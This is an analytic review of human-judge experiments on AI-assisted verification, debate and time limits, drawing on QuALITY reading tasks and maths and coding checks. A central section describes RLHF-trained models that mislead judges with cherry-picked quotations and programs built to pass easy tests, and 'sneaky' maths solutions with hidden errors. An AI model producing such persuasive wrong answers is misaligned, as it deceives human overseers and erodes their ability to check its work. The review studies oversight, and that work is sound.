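Participants correctly judged 72.5% of the statements they checked with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 90 checks per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real ten-point gain, so it doesn't show that participants were equally accurate with both tools. They also chose which statements to check, and checking mostly correct statements is a different task from checking mostly errors.

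This experiment limited the number of checks but not the time participants could spend on each one. It therefore measures how fast people work with better pointers, and is only weak evidence of how accurate they would be if they were stopped after two minutes. Accuracy per check also leaves out errors that nobody checks. One participant said there was no way they would verify a sentence that U-Lens had not marked.

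Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found higher accuracy without extra time. They showed 125 undergraduates AI-written solutions to school maths problems and asked whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Each student saw the solutions in one of four formats: plain text, text with highlights that the student could step through, something like computer code, or a diagram of linked steps.

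Students with plain text were right 73.5% of the time and took 64.7 seconds per solution. With the diagram, they were right 85.6% of the time and took 57.9 seconds. Students were more accurate with all three interactive formats than with plain text, by a statistically significant margin, but they weren't significantly faster with any of them.

Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called everything wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. Finding the exact faulty step is better evidence because it is much harder to do by guessing, and students did so 85.2% of the time with the diagram and 66.1% with plain text. The paper also reports the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time, which can hardly be right for all three. Every student had an explanation, so the experiment compares forms of help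 and has no unaided group.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), readers gave better answers when AI-generated links connected related parts of a document, and they took about as long as readers without the links. The paper suggests that they found the relevant details faster and spent the saved time double-checking. If so, the links saved time, and readers chose to use it to answer more accurately.

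Whether AI help improves accuracy or speed may also depend on the judge. *VERA* (2026) tested a dashboard for people who assess AI systems against the EU's AI Act. Ten participants answered questions using either the dashboard or the raw files behind it. The two who did best with the raw files, getting five of six questions right, kept their scores with the dashboard and roughly halved their time. One of the weakest went from none right to two and took 20 seconds longer. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but these results fit the formula, since a judge near the maximum score can only gain speed, while one far below it can gain accuracy.

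### More help where there is more to read

If AI help makes up for missing time, it should improve accuracy more when the material is longer. The best test of this so far is *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), in which 917 people answered factual questions about news and history clips, some under a minute long and others one to five minutes. Some participants could also question an assistant built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had processed the clips.

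People with the assistant finished about 10% faster with short clips and 25% faster with long ones. The assistant improved accuracy mainly on long clips. Among people who had not watched the part of a long clip that held the answer, about 50% were right without the assistant and 85% with it. Among those who had watched that part, the figures were 86% and 93%. Participants chose what to watch, so those who saw the relevant part may differ in other ways from those who didn't, but the researchers assigned the assistant at random.

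Participants in this experiment had 15 minutes for each set of three clips, and the longest set ran for less than ten, so they skipped footage by choice. AI help can therefore make up for time that judges have but don't use, which may be the more common case outside the laboratory. The risk is that judges then rely on the assistant alone. When the researchers secretly switched to an assistant that gave false answers, accuracy fell well below that of people with no help.

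### Newer models on the QuALITY questions

Judges could improve on the 52-billion-parameter model, but current models are much stronger. The nearest recent counterpart to the 2022 experiment is *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 300 questions from QuALITY's HARD subset, with a soft limit of ten minutes. On the 180 questions kept for testing, single unaided judges were right 51.5% of the time and majorities 61.1%. The model alone scored 80.6%, more than the average assisted judge scored in 2022, even though the 2026 questions were harder.

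A hurried judge who copied GPT-5-mini's answers would therefore gain 29 points, about as much as Bowman's judges gained by careful questioning. In that sense, it is now almost trivially true that AI help makes up for missing time on these questions. But a judge who copies the model is no more accurate than the model alone and can't catch its mistakes.

Xu and colleagues tested AI help only on questions where the model was least confident, using 191 questions from QuALITY and seven other sets. In one condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the questions kept for testing, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17 points on questions the model got right and 5 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it got wrong. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of overreliance,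 or accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong.

In the other condition, the model split each question into smaller ones, answered them, and sent a person the ones where its confidence was low. Accuracy on the QuALITY questions rose by 25 points. But the model sent a person only 0.5% of the smaller questions from QuALITY, so this result doesn't show whether a judge with five minutes and a current model would still do better than the model alone, as the judges did in 2022.

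## The view that a few more minutes change little

Two experiments from 2022 gave less encouraging results than the chat-assistant study. Both used questions from QuALITY and let judges search the story under a time limit. Judges did about as well with a slightly longer limit as with a shorter one, and reading arguments for the competing answers did not make them more accurate. On this view, accuracy barely changes over the few minutes a hurried judge has, and it depends more on what the judge sees than on how long they have to look at it.

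People wrote all the arguments in these experiments. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) explains that language models of the time handled long texts poorly, so skilled, well-paid writers gave a better idea of whether the approach could work at all. Like the chat-assistant study, these experiments used reading time as a substitute for expertise.

### Ninety seconds with the story

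Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, kept only the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer from each question's four options. They counted a wrong answer as tempting if at least three of the five hurried readers in QuALITY's speed check had chosen it, or if most of those who read the whole story had named it the best wrong answer.

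Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for whichever option the team assigned them. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, supported by one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because a wrong answer is harder to defend.

The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a short reading test. A judge read the question and its two options without a time limit, then pressed a button that started a 90-second timer and revealed the story. Depending on the condition, the judge saw the story alone, the story with the snippets for both options, or the story with the snippets and the arguments. Clicking on a snippet took the judge to its place in the story. When the 90 seconds ran out, everything except the question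 and options disappeared, and the judge had 30 seconds to choose. Each judge rotated through the three conditions but never answered the same question twice.

Parrish and colleagues printed the accuracy figures separately for three groups of questions, depending on which readers the wrong option had tempted.

| What the judge saw | Median time | Option tempted hurried and unhurried readers | Option tempted hurried readers only | Option tempted unhurried readers only |
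|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 69 seconds | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and snippets | 54 seconds | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 57 seconds | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

About half of the questions belong to the first group. Overall accuracy was therefore between 65% and 69% with the story alone, about 73% with snippets, and 70% or 71% with snippets and arguments. Snippets raised accuracy by roughly five to eight points and cut the median time by 15 seconds. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy by two or three points and lengthened the median time by three seconds.

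The team could not convincingly explain why judges with only the story did best on questions whose wrong option had tempted only hurried readers. Regression to the mean may be part of the reason, because three of five hurried readers can pick the same wrong option partly by luck. A wrong option that impressed people who knew the whole story is more likely to mislead someone new.

### Why quotations helped and arguments did not

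Two arguments of 500 characters each come to about 170 words, or 40 seconds of reading at an ordinary pace. Yet judges who had arguments took only three seconds longer than judges who had snippets alone. Unless the arguments were much shorter than the limit, most judges either skimmed them or spent less time on the story. Reading both arguments and every snippet at full length would have taken nearly all of the 90 seconds, leaving almost no time to look anything up.

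Parrish and colleagues surveyed 91 of the judges afterwards. Fifty-one had chosen to use the arguments, 21 had ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading, and the other 19 gave answers that fit neither group. Judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than judges who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Careful people may be more likely to read snippets, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions, which supports the same conclusion.

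A snippet saves the judge a search, and the judge can check with one click whether it means the same thing in context. The judges who questioned a chat assistant in the five-minute experiment also relied mostly on quotations. An argument is harder to check because the judge has to figure out what it omits.

In one published example, the question asks for the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some humans. The correct answer is that it must deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both arguments quote the same line, which says that the ship's masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The argument for the wrong answer is that only bounty hunters would insist on unharmed captives. The story never mentions bounty hunters, and a judge can discover that in a few seconds by searching for the word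 "bounty", without reading either argument.

Judges also favoured options with more support. When arguments were on the screen, each extra snippet for an option raised the share of judges who chose it by 4.2 percentage points, and every ten extra words of argument raised it by about 1.2 points. Arguments for correct answers were not significantly longer than arguments for wrong ones, so length was not a reliable guide to the correct answer.

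### Sixty, 90 and 120 seconds

The same study includes a pilot that comes closer than anything else here to a measured curve of accuracy against time. While the writers were still working, a separate group of judges, five per question, assessed each batch of arguments so that the team could pay bonuses and give the writers feedback. In the first round, every judge had 60 seconds. Several of those who saw arguments felt they had too little time to read them, so in the second round the team allowed 90 seconds on half of the questions. In the third round, the limit was 90 seconds on half and 120 seconds on the rest.

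In the main text, Parrish and colleagues report that the time limit made virtually no difference, and that judges were slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. In the appendix, they report a very small gain from raising the limit to 90 seconds, and add that longer limits helped most when judges had only the story. Both accounts could be right if accuracy rose a little from 60 to 90 seconds and then fell slightly in the conditions with help. They published the pilot results as a bar chart of how many judges got each question right, without percentages, so the exact size of either effect isn't known.

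The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of time from that of practice. All of the 120-second judgments came from the last round, and most of the 60-second ones probably came from the first. In the main experiment, judges improved by about four points between their first ten questions and their last ten. Pilot judges who improved just as much might have scored 68% in the first round, 70% in the second and 72% in the third. If time made no difference and the rounds were of equal size, their average accuracy would be 68.7% at 60 seconds, 71% at 90 and 72% at 120. Practice alone would account for that rise of more than three points.

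The writers were learning too. After each round they saw how many judges had chosen their arguments, and they earned five times as much for a successful wrong argument as for a successful correct one. If their wrong arguments became more convincing, accuracy would have fallen in later rounds, but only when judges saw the arguments. Together with the judges' own practice, this would produce the pattern in the appendix, where the gains from "more time" were largest when judges had only the story.

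A fairer test would compare 60 with 90 seconds within the second round, and 90 with 120 seconds within the third, because each round's questions were written at the same stage and went to the same pool of judges. The published chart groups the judgments by time limit, not by round.

The 55 pilot judges were also unusually good at working fast. To join, they had to score above 85% on a reading test, then beat chance in at least two of the three conditions in a timed trial run. People who have shown they can find an answer in a minute may gain less from a second minute than ordinary readers would.

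### Five minutes and a rebuttal

The arguments may have failed because each writer argued separately, so neither pointed out flaws in the other's argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, tested this by adding a counter-argument to each original argument. They also gave judges more time.

The team hired 32 judges through the freelancing platform Upwork and ran a pilot to see how long people needed. Judges first answered using only the written help, with no time limit, then answered again after seeing the counter-arguments. Finally, they had up to five minutes with the story before giving a third answer. The team kept the 16 judges who did best at this last stage. They had taken a median of 73 seconds on the first answer, 56 on the second and 117 on the third.

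For the main experiment, the team limited each judgment to five minutes so that judges would have enough time even on the longer and harder questions. They based the limit on the time within which three quarters of answers had come at the first stage (101 seconds) and at the last stage (195 seconds), a total of 296 seconds. Few judges can have felt hurried, so the study is a good test of whether arguments help when time is adequate, but not of what time pressure does.

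Judges could search the story throughout and saw either the snippets alone or the snippets with the arguments. They answered each question twice, before and after the second round of material, on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. Under the original bonus scheme, abstaining paid off only for judges who were less than 60% sure. The team later raised this threshold to 75% because judges were more confident than expected, and told them that abstaining was far better than being wrong.

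| Bonus scheme | Judgment | Help besides the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when the judge answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60% | First | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Abstain below 60% | First | Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Abstain below 60% | Second | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Abstain below 60% | Second | Snippets, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
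| Abstain below 75% | First | Snippets | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Abstain below 75% | First | Snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Abstain below 75% | Second | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Abstain below 75% | Second | Snippets, arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

The last column excludes abstentions. Under the original scheme, judges who read arguments were right two or three points less often, wrong about three points more often, and confidently wrong more often. When abstaining paid better, the arguments made no difference to how often a judge who gave an answer was right. Neither difference was statistically significant once the team excluded abstentions. Parrish and colleagues conclude that arguments may do some harm when little is at stake and have no effect when judges must be more confident.

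The rows without arguments provide a small test of extra time, because these judges had up to five more minutes with the story between their first and second judgments. Under the original scheme, they were right 74.8% of the time both times. Under the stricter scheme, they abstained less at the second judgment and gave more correct answers, while the share of wrong answers stayed at 13.7%. But people who have just committed to an answer may not look very hard for reasons to change it, so a second look probably helps less than the same minutes in one sitting.

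The two studies differ in more than the time allowed, so their results don't form a single curve. With snippets, judges were right about 73% of the time with a 90-second limit and 74.8% with five minutes. But the five-minute judges could abstain, and the 90-second judges had to choose. If the five-minute judges had guessed instead of abstaining, they would have been right about 79% of the time. They were also the best half of a group the team had already picked for its writing and relevant work experience. The rise of two to six points therefore includes the effect of better judges, and the effect of time alone might be smaller.

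### A flat curve or too little data

To check whether an experiment could have detected a difference, suppose that true accuracy is p₁ under one condition and p₂ under the other. The number of independent judgments needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 limits the chance of missing a real difference to 20%. Telling 72% from 75% takes 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.1875) / 0.0009, or about 3,400 judgments per condition. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small differences take many more judgments to detect. A ten-point gain, from 72% to 82%, needs only about 270 judgments per condition, while a one-point gain needs about 31,000.

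The main single-turn experiment was large enough by this standard. The released dataset covers 1,472 questions, and three judges answered each one in each condition. That makes about 4,400 judgments per condition, which would usually be enough to detect a three-point difference. The real precision is somewhat lower because 194 people made all the judgments, so they are not fully independent. Still, accuracy was lower with the arguments in all three groups of questions, which is good evidence that they added nothing useful to the snippets at 90 seconds.

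The pilot was probably too small to detect a gain of two or three points from the extra half minute, though a gain of that size would be quite valuable. If it covered the same 1,472 questions in three equal rounds, about 245 questions had the 120-second limit. With five judges each, that is roughly 1,200 judgments per condition, compared with about 2,450 at 90 seconds. A pilot this small would usually detect only differences of about four and a half points or more.

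The two-turn study had the fewest judges. Confirming a real drop from 74.8% to 72.8% would take about 7,600 judgments per condition, or 475 from each of 16 judges. The team compared each judge's own results across conditions, which needs fewer judgments, but one of the reported tests appears to include only 13 judges. The study can rule out a large benefit from arguments but can't distinguish a small harm from no effect, and the team reports the drop as not significant.

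Even if accuracy were flat between 60 and 120 seconds, it would have to rise with more time. Individual workers in QuALITY's untimed check chose the right answer from four options 91.2% of the time, while judges with the story and 90 seconds chose correctly between two options about 67% of the time. In 120 seconds a judge can read only about an eighth of a 4,000-word story, so at either limit judges have to search the story instead of reading it through.

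The flat result is also compatible with accuracy that keeps rising with time. Suppose unaided accuracy climbs in a straight line from 67% at 90 seconds to 91.2% at 20 minutes, roughly the time it takes to read the story. It then rises by 1.3 points between 60 and 120 seconds, and detecting that would take about 20,000 judgments at each limit. If the gap to 91.2% instead halves every five minutes, accuracy rises by 3.4 points over the same minute, and detecting that would take about 3,100 judgments at each limit. Either curve could look flat in the pilot. On both curves, one extra minute adds little accuracy, but 15 extra minutes give a judge most of the possible gain.

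Parrish and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that judges rushed as much at 120 seconds as at 60, but they would then have expected results to vary more between judges. They also found no correlation between a judge's accuracy and the average time they took. This is weak evidence either way, because judges chose how long to take and most stopped before 90 seconds.

### What might explain the failure of the arguments

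Poorly written arguments are an unlikely explanation. In the two-turn study, members of the team read four of the stories and rated the arguments from 1 to 10, where 10 meant they could not think of a better one. Arguments for correct answers averaged 7.5 and arguments for wrong answers 7.2. Counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1 respectively, and at least 85% of them clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer. The raters were checking their own experiment, but their ratings were usually within two points of each other.

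The type of question may matter more. On some questions, one answer is plainly true to the story and the other is false, so the writer defending the false answer has to quote out of context or lie. Other questions ask for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and on these Parrish and colleagues found the two arguments about equally convincing. Beth Barnes, who had run debates about long texts, replied to Bowman's post that readers often can't say which words made them think a passage implies something, so a debater who is right may be unable to show why. She also warned that the evidence may be spread across many quotations that each prove little.

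Distrust is another possible explanation. Nearly a quarter of the surveyed judges in the single-turn study had stopped using the arguments because they knew one of the two was misleading and had sometimes fallen for it. The team calls general mistrust a sensible strategy but had not intended judges to ignore the arguments. Bowman's own explanation is that judges can't reliably identify the misleading argument within the 90-second limit. He expected single-turn debate to need an extremely careful judge, and it is hard to be that careful in so little time.

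Seeing the story could also have made the arguments redundant for the judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi, Bowman and colleagues (2023) suggest that judges may learn more from skimming the story for 90 seconds than from anything the debaters write, and so pay the arguments little attention. They add that the earlier writers never had to defend an argument for more than one reply, and that judges could not ask them questions. When Michael and colleagues hid the story and removed both limits, judges were right 84% of the time. They warn that this figure is not comparable with the earlier ones, and because they changed several things at once, it can't show which change mattered.

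If skimming the story takes the judge's attention away from the arguments, extra time should help judges who have the story more than judges who depend on the debaters. The pilot results in the appendix weakly support this, since longer time limits helped most when judges had only the story, but practice could have produced the same pattern.

Researchers still cite the two studies as evidence that short debates do not help on these questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe the results since then as mixed. In their own experiment, people judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, with no source text to search, before and after reading a short debate between two copies of an AI model. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The judges started below the 50% expected from guessing,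 partly because the design ensured that about half of them began with a false belief about the topic. People reading a story in a hurry mostly lack information and seldom hold a firm false belief, so a debate has less to correct.

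## The view that extra time does not protect judges from persuasive wrong answers

In the two debate experiments from 2022, people wrote the arguments, and reading them lowered judges' accuracy by a few points at most. Arguments from a language model could lower it more if the model's training rewarded whatever people approve of. On this view, AI help can leave a judge less accurate than no help. More time may not restore the lost accuracy, because the judge spends some of it reading text that argues for the wrong answer.

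### Training a model on human approval

The main evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to get high predicted ratings. If people approve of some wrong answers, this training can reward the model for producing more of them.

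The team tested the same models before and after this training. For the reading task, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw the question, story, answer and argument, and had three minutes. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run their own tests. Judges gave their confidence that the output was correct, and the team counted anything above 50% as approval. Judges did not know which version of the model they were checking, and they earned more for correct decisions.

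Wen and colleagues used three rewards. The "task-specific" reward for reading imitated people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions. The "general" reward came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, because judges in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

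| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | False positive rate, before and after training | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that judges accepted. The team calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison covers the same questions.

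Training barely changed how often the models were right. If we treat that share as constant, we can use the table to estimate how many of the extra approvals went to wrong answers, since approving a wrong answer adds an error and approving a correct one removes an error. For programs, approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the general reward, wrong answers accounted for about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approvals. With the task-specific reward, judges approved more wrong answers and fewer correct ones.

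Error rates rose for most judges, not just a few gullible ones. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% on programs. The judges tried just as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they made more mistakes.

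The experiment had no unaided judges, so it can't show directly that the arguments made judges less accurate. The closest comparison is the single-turn debate study, where judges with only the story and 90 seconds chose correctly between two answers 65% to 69% of the time. Wen's judges had twice as long and were right 41.5% of the time after task-specific training and 51.8% after general training. The two studies used different people and questions, and Wen's team counted unsure judges as rejecting the answer. But 41.5% is below the 50% expected from guessing, which is hard to explain unless the arguments misled people.

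### How the wrong answers survived checking

One QuALITY question asks whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in the story, are robots or an alien race. The correct answer is robots, but the model chose aliens both before and after training. Before training, it supported this answer with a line in which a character says he is happy, and the judge noticed that the line was irrelevant. After training, it quoted a passage about ruling from beyond the stars, and the judge wrote that this gave the evidence needed.

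Judges can catch an invented quotation by searching the story for it, as those in the five-minute chat experiment did. But Wen and colleagues describe the Belphin passage as cherry-picked from the story, and a search can't show that a real quotation is being used to support a false claim. The judge has to read the surrounding scenes, which takes much longer. The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot.

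The programs suggest a stronger reason why extra time might not help. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but after training, some wrong programs passed every test the judge tried. One passed all four of its judge's tests although it passed only 26.8% of the official tests that came with the problem. It would have passed four randomly chosen official tests only about one time in 200. Judges' tests were much easier than the official ones, and training had rewarded passing easy tests. A judge who spent ten more minutes writing easy tests would probably have become more confident in the wrong verdict.

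The trained model's programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so judges relied more on tests and less on following the logic.

### The re-examination of the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reports serious problems in the code behind the experiment. The reward model was not given the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average text. In a check using GPT-4o, 86% to 89% of the shortened stories were classified as lacking the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

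They then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. With Llama 3.1 and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen's team replied that they deliberately limited the reward model's information because human evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper doesn't mention this choice. They accept that training on approval can in principle teach a model to mislead people, but they object to using this experiment as evidence that standard training does so.

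The criticism weakens the claim about training much more than the claim about judges. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three set-ups. They found that roughly a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but did not retrain the programming model. Whatever made the arguments persuasive, people who had the whole story and three minutes accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers accompanied by those arguments.

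However, the faulty set-up does affect how often judges would see persuasive wrong answers. A model that cannot see most of the story is wrong about half the time. Current models answer more than 90% of QuALITY questions correctly when given the full text, so a judge using one would see far fewer wrong answers, though each could be just as convincing.

### Checking maths solutions in 45 seconds

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained models at OpenAI to write solutions to grade-school maths problems, then measured how well people could check them. In the main human experiment, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution and made 15,983 judgments. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the model. They could not use scratch paper or a calculator, and were told they might not have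 time to read everything.

A model trained only to get the right answer became good at maths, but its solutions grew longer and eventually unintelligible. People judged them less accurately and more slowly. The training did not reward persuasion, so a model can become harder to check without learning to convince anyone.

The team then tried training a model to write solutions that are easy to check. In each round, a much smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model then earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and wrong ones in a "sneaky" role.

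Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. People judged the sneaky solutions fairly accurately at first, but less accurately in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues show both trends in graphs.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker than that on helpful ones. It comes from an earlier pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit, which the team calls potentially flawed. The participants judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice can't easily do so because it would normally have made them more accurate in later rounds.

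Two examples show how the wrong solutions changed between rounds. In an early round, a wrong solution to a problem about lemonade sales begins by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade". In a later round, a solution works out how much two flatmates should each pay to paint 1,150 square feet when a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. Every step is sensible except the division of 1,150 by 400, which it gives as 3.25 instead of 2.875. Its answer is therefore four gallons and $100 each, when the flatmates need only three gallons and should pay $75 each.

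A judge who does that one division will find the mistake. In 45 seconds, most people can read the solution but can't recalculate every line. Another minute might be enough, so a model that produces subtler mistakes may increase the time judges need without lowering the accuracy they eventually reach.

### Answers with and without an explanation

The experiments so far compared different versions of an AI's output. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing judges with and without AI explanations. In the study, 19 undergraduates judged whether answers to competition-style maths problems were correct. Each student saw eight problems with only the AI's final answer, and eight others with the answer and the AI's written reasoning.

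Students were right 83.6% of the time when given only the answer and 80.9% when also given the reasoning. The difference is about four judgments out of roughly 150 in each condition, and detecting a real difference of that size would take about 3,100 judgments per condition. The study therefore doesn't show that the reasoning did harm, though it suggests that the reasoning gave little help to these students, who had passed a maths test to take part and could presumably work out many of the answers themselves.

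The time limit may not have constrained the students much either. On each item, a warning appeared after three minutes and the platform submitted the student's answer after four, but the average student finished all 17 items in 27.2 minutes, or about 96 seconds per item, including the time for rating confidence. The result is best read as showing how capable judges perform when the time limit matters little.

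Zhu and colleagues also used AI models as judges to test how training affects explanations. On grade-school problems, they looked at wrong answers that the judges had accepted when shown only the answer. When the judges could also read the reasoning of Tulu 3.1, an openly available model, they rejected 71.7% of these answers at one stage of the model's training, but only 60.2% after it was trained further on people's preferences. Stronger models also tended to make mistakes that were harder to catch.

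This independently supports the worry that Wen's team raised, and it comes from a publicly released model, not from the code that Chandna and colleagues criticised. But the judges were AI models, and the result has another possible explanation. As a model improves, it stops making its easiest mistakes, so the remaining ones may be harder to spot even if its explanations are no more persuasive.

### Evidence that points the wrong way

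In the evidence-accumulation model, more time could make a judge less accurate. If an AI's argument turns the drift rate negative, the evidence favours the wrong answer on average, so accuracy falls below 50% and keeps falling as the judge takes more time.

Suppose a judge must answer at a fixed time t, so that accuracy is Φ(v√t / s). The noise s is 1, and the drift rate v is 0.4 per minute without AI help. An AI's argument raises the drift rate to 0.8 when it supports the correct answer and lowers it to −0.2 when it supports the wrong one. These values are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

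| Time allowed | Unaided | AI argues for the correct answer | AI argues for the wrong answer | Average if the AI is wrong 20% of the time | Average if the AI is wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 66% | 79% | 42% | 71% | 60% |
| 3 minutes | 76% | 92% | 36% | 81% | 64% |
| 10 minutes | 90% | 99% | 26% | 85% | 63% |
| 30 minutes | 99% | nearly 100% | 14% | 83% | 57% |

When the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the assisted judge is more accurate than the unaided judge at one and three minutes but less accurate at ten and thirty. The assisted judge's accuracy peaks above 80%, then falls back towards 80%. With unlimited time, this judge ends up agreeing with the AI on everything, and the AI argues for the correct answer on 80% of questions. When the AI is wrong half the time, the assisted judge is less accurate than the unaided judge at every time in the table.

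Accuracy rises and then falls because the gains come faster than the losses. On questions where the AI is right, the judge soon becomes nearly certain and has almost no accuracy left to gain. On questions where the AI is wrong, the evidence is weaker and builds up slowly, so the judge is still losing accuracy after half an hour.

The illustration holds only if the judge's evidence keeps favoring the wrong answer. That is plausible if the argument changes how the judge reads the story, for example by making an ambiguous scene look like support for the wrong answer. It is also plausible for a programmer who keeps writing easy tests that a faulty program will pass. It is less plausible for someone who reads a short argument once and then spends the remaining time on the story.

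### A lower point or a falling curve

The strongest reply is that none of these experiments varied the time allowed. Wen's team gave judges three minutes for reading tasks and ten for programs. Kirchner's team gave them 45 seconds, or a minute in the pilot. Zhu's students all had the same time limits. Each experiment can therefore show that judges are less accurate with one kind of text than with another under a given time limit, but not that the same judges would get worse, or fail to improve, with more time.

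The 18 extra seconds that Wen's judges spent on the trained model's programs don't fill this gap. The judges chose to spend that time, probably because the programs were harder to understand, so the extra time and the higher error rate may have the same cause. The reading judges used their full three minutes, which also counts slightly against the view because it suggests that many were still checking when time ran out.

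Suppose we change the illustration so that the judge first spends one minute reading a misleading argument, which pushes them towards the wrong answer with a drift rate of −1. The judge then turns to the story, with the unaided drift rate of 0.4. Accuracy is 16% after the first minute, 45% after three, 79% after ten and 97% after thirty. The argument delays the judge but hardly lowers the accuracy they can eventually reach.

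After three minutes, the judge who reads one misleading argument and moves on is right 45% of the time, and the judge who keeps collecting misleading evidence is right 36% of the time. Both figures are below chance and not far from the 41.5% in Wen's experiment. After half an hour, the first judge is right 97% of the time and the second 14%.

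## Time allowed and time taken give different curves

To learn whether a judge recovers from a misleading argument or is misled further, researchers need to know how the same judge would answer with more time. Often they know instead how long each judge chose to take and whether the slower answers were better. The four views disagree partly because they rely on these two kinds of evidence to different degrees. The view that accuracy rises and then levels off rests mainly on experiments that controlled when people answered, while the view that a few more minutes change little also draws on studies in which judges could stop early.

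The experimenter sets the time allowed, but the judge decides how much of it to use. That decision depends on how hard the question is, how skilled the judge is and how soon the judge feels sure, and all three are related to accuracy. A graph of accuracy against time taken therefore reflects these factors as well as any effect of time itself.

### How time can help on every question and still look harmful

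Suppose a study contains equal numbers of four kinds of answer.

| Question | Time taken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 seconds | 85% |
| Easy | 30 seconds | 95% |
| Hard | 60 seconds | 60% |
| Hard | 90 seconds | 70% |

Accuracy is ten percentage points higher with ten more seconds on easy questions and with 30 more seconds on hard ones. But a researcher who can't tell easy questions from hard ones sees that answers within 30 seconds are right 90% of the time and slower answers 65%. A straight line fitted to all four data points falls by 3.5 percentage points for every ten extra seconds. If the extra time causes the gains within each kind of question, a judge who spends 50% longer on every question would go from 72.5% to 82.5%.

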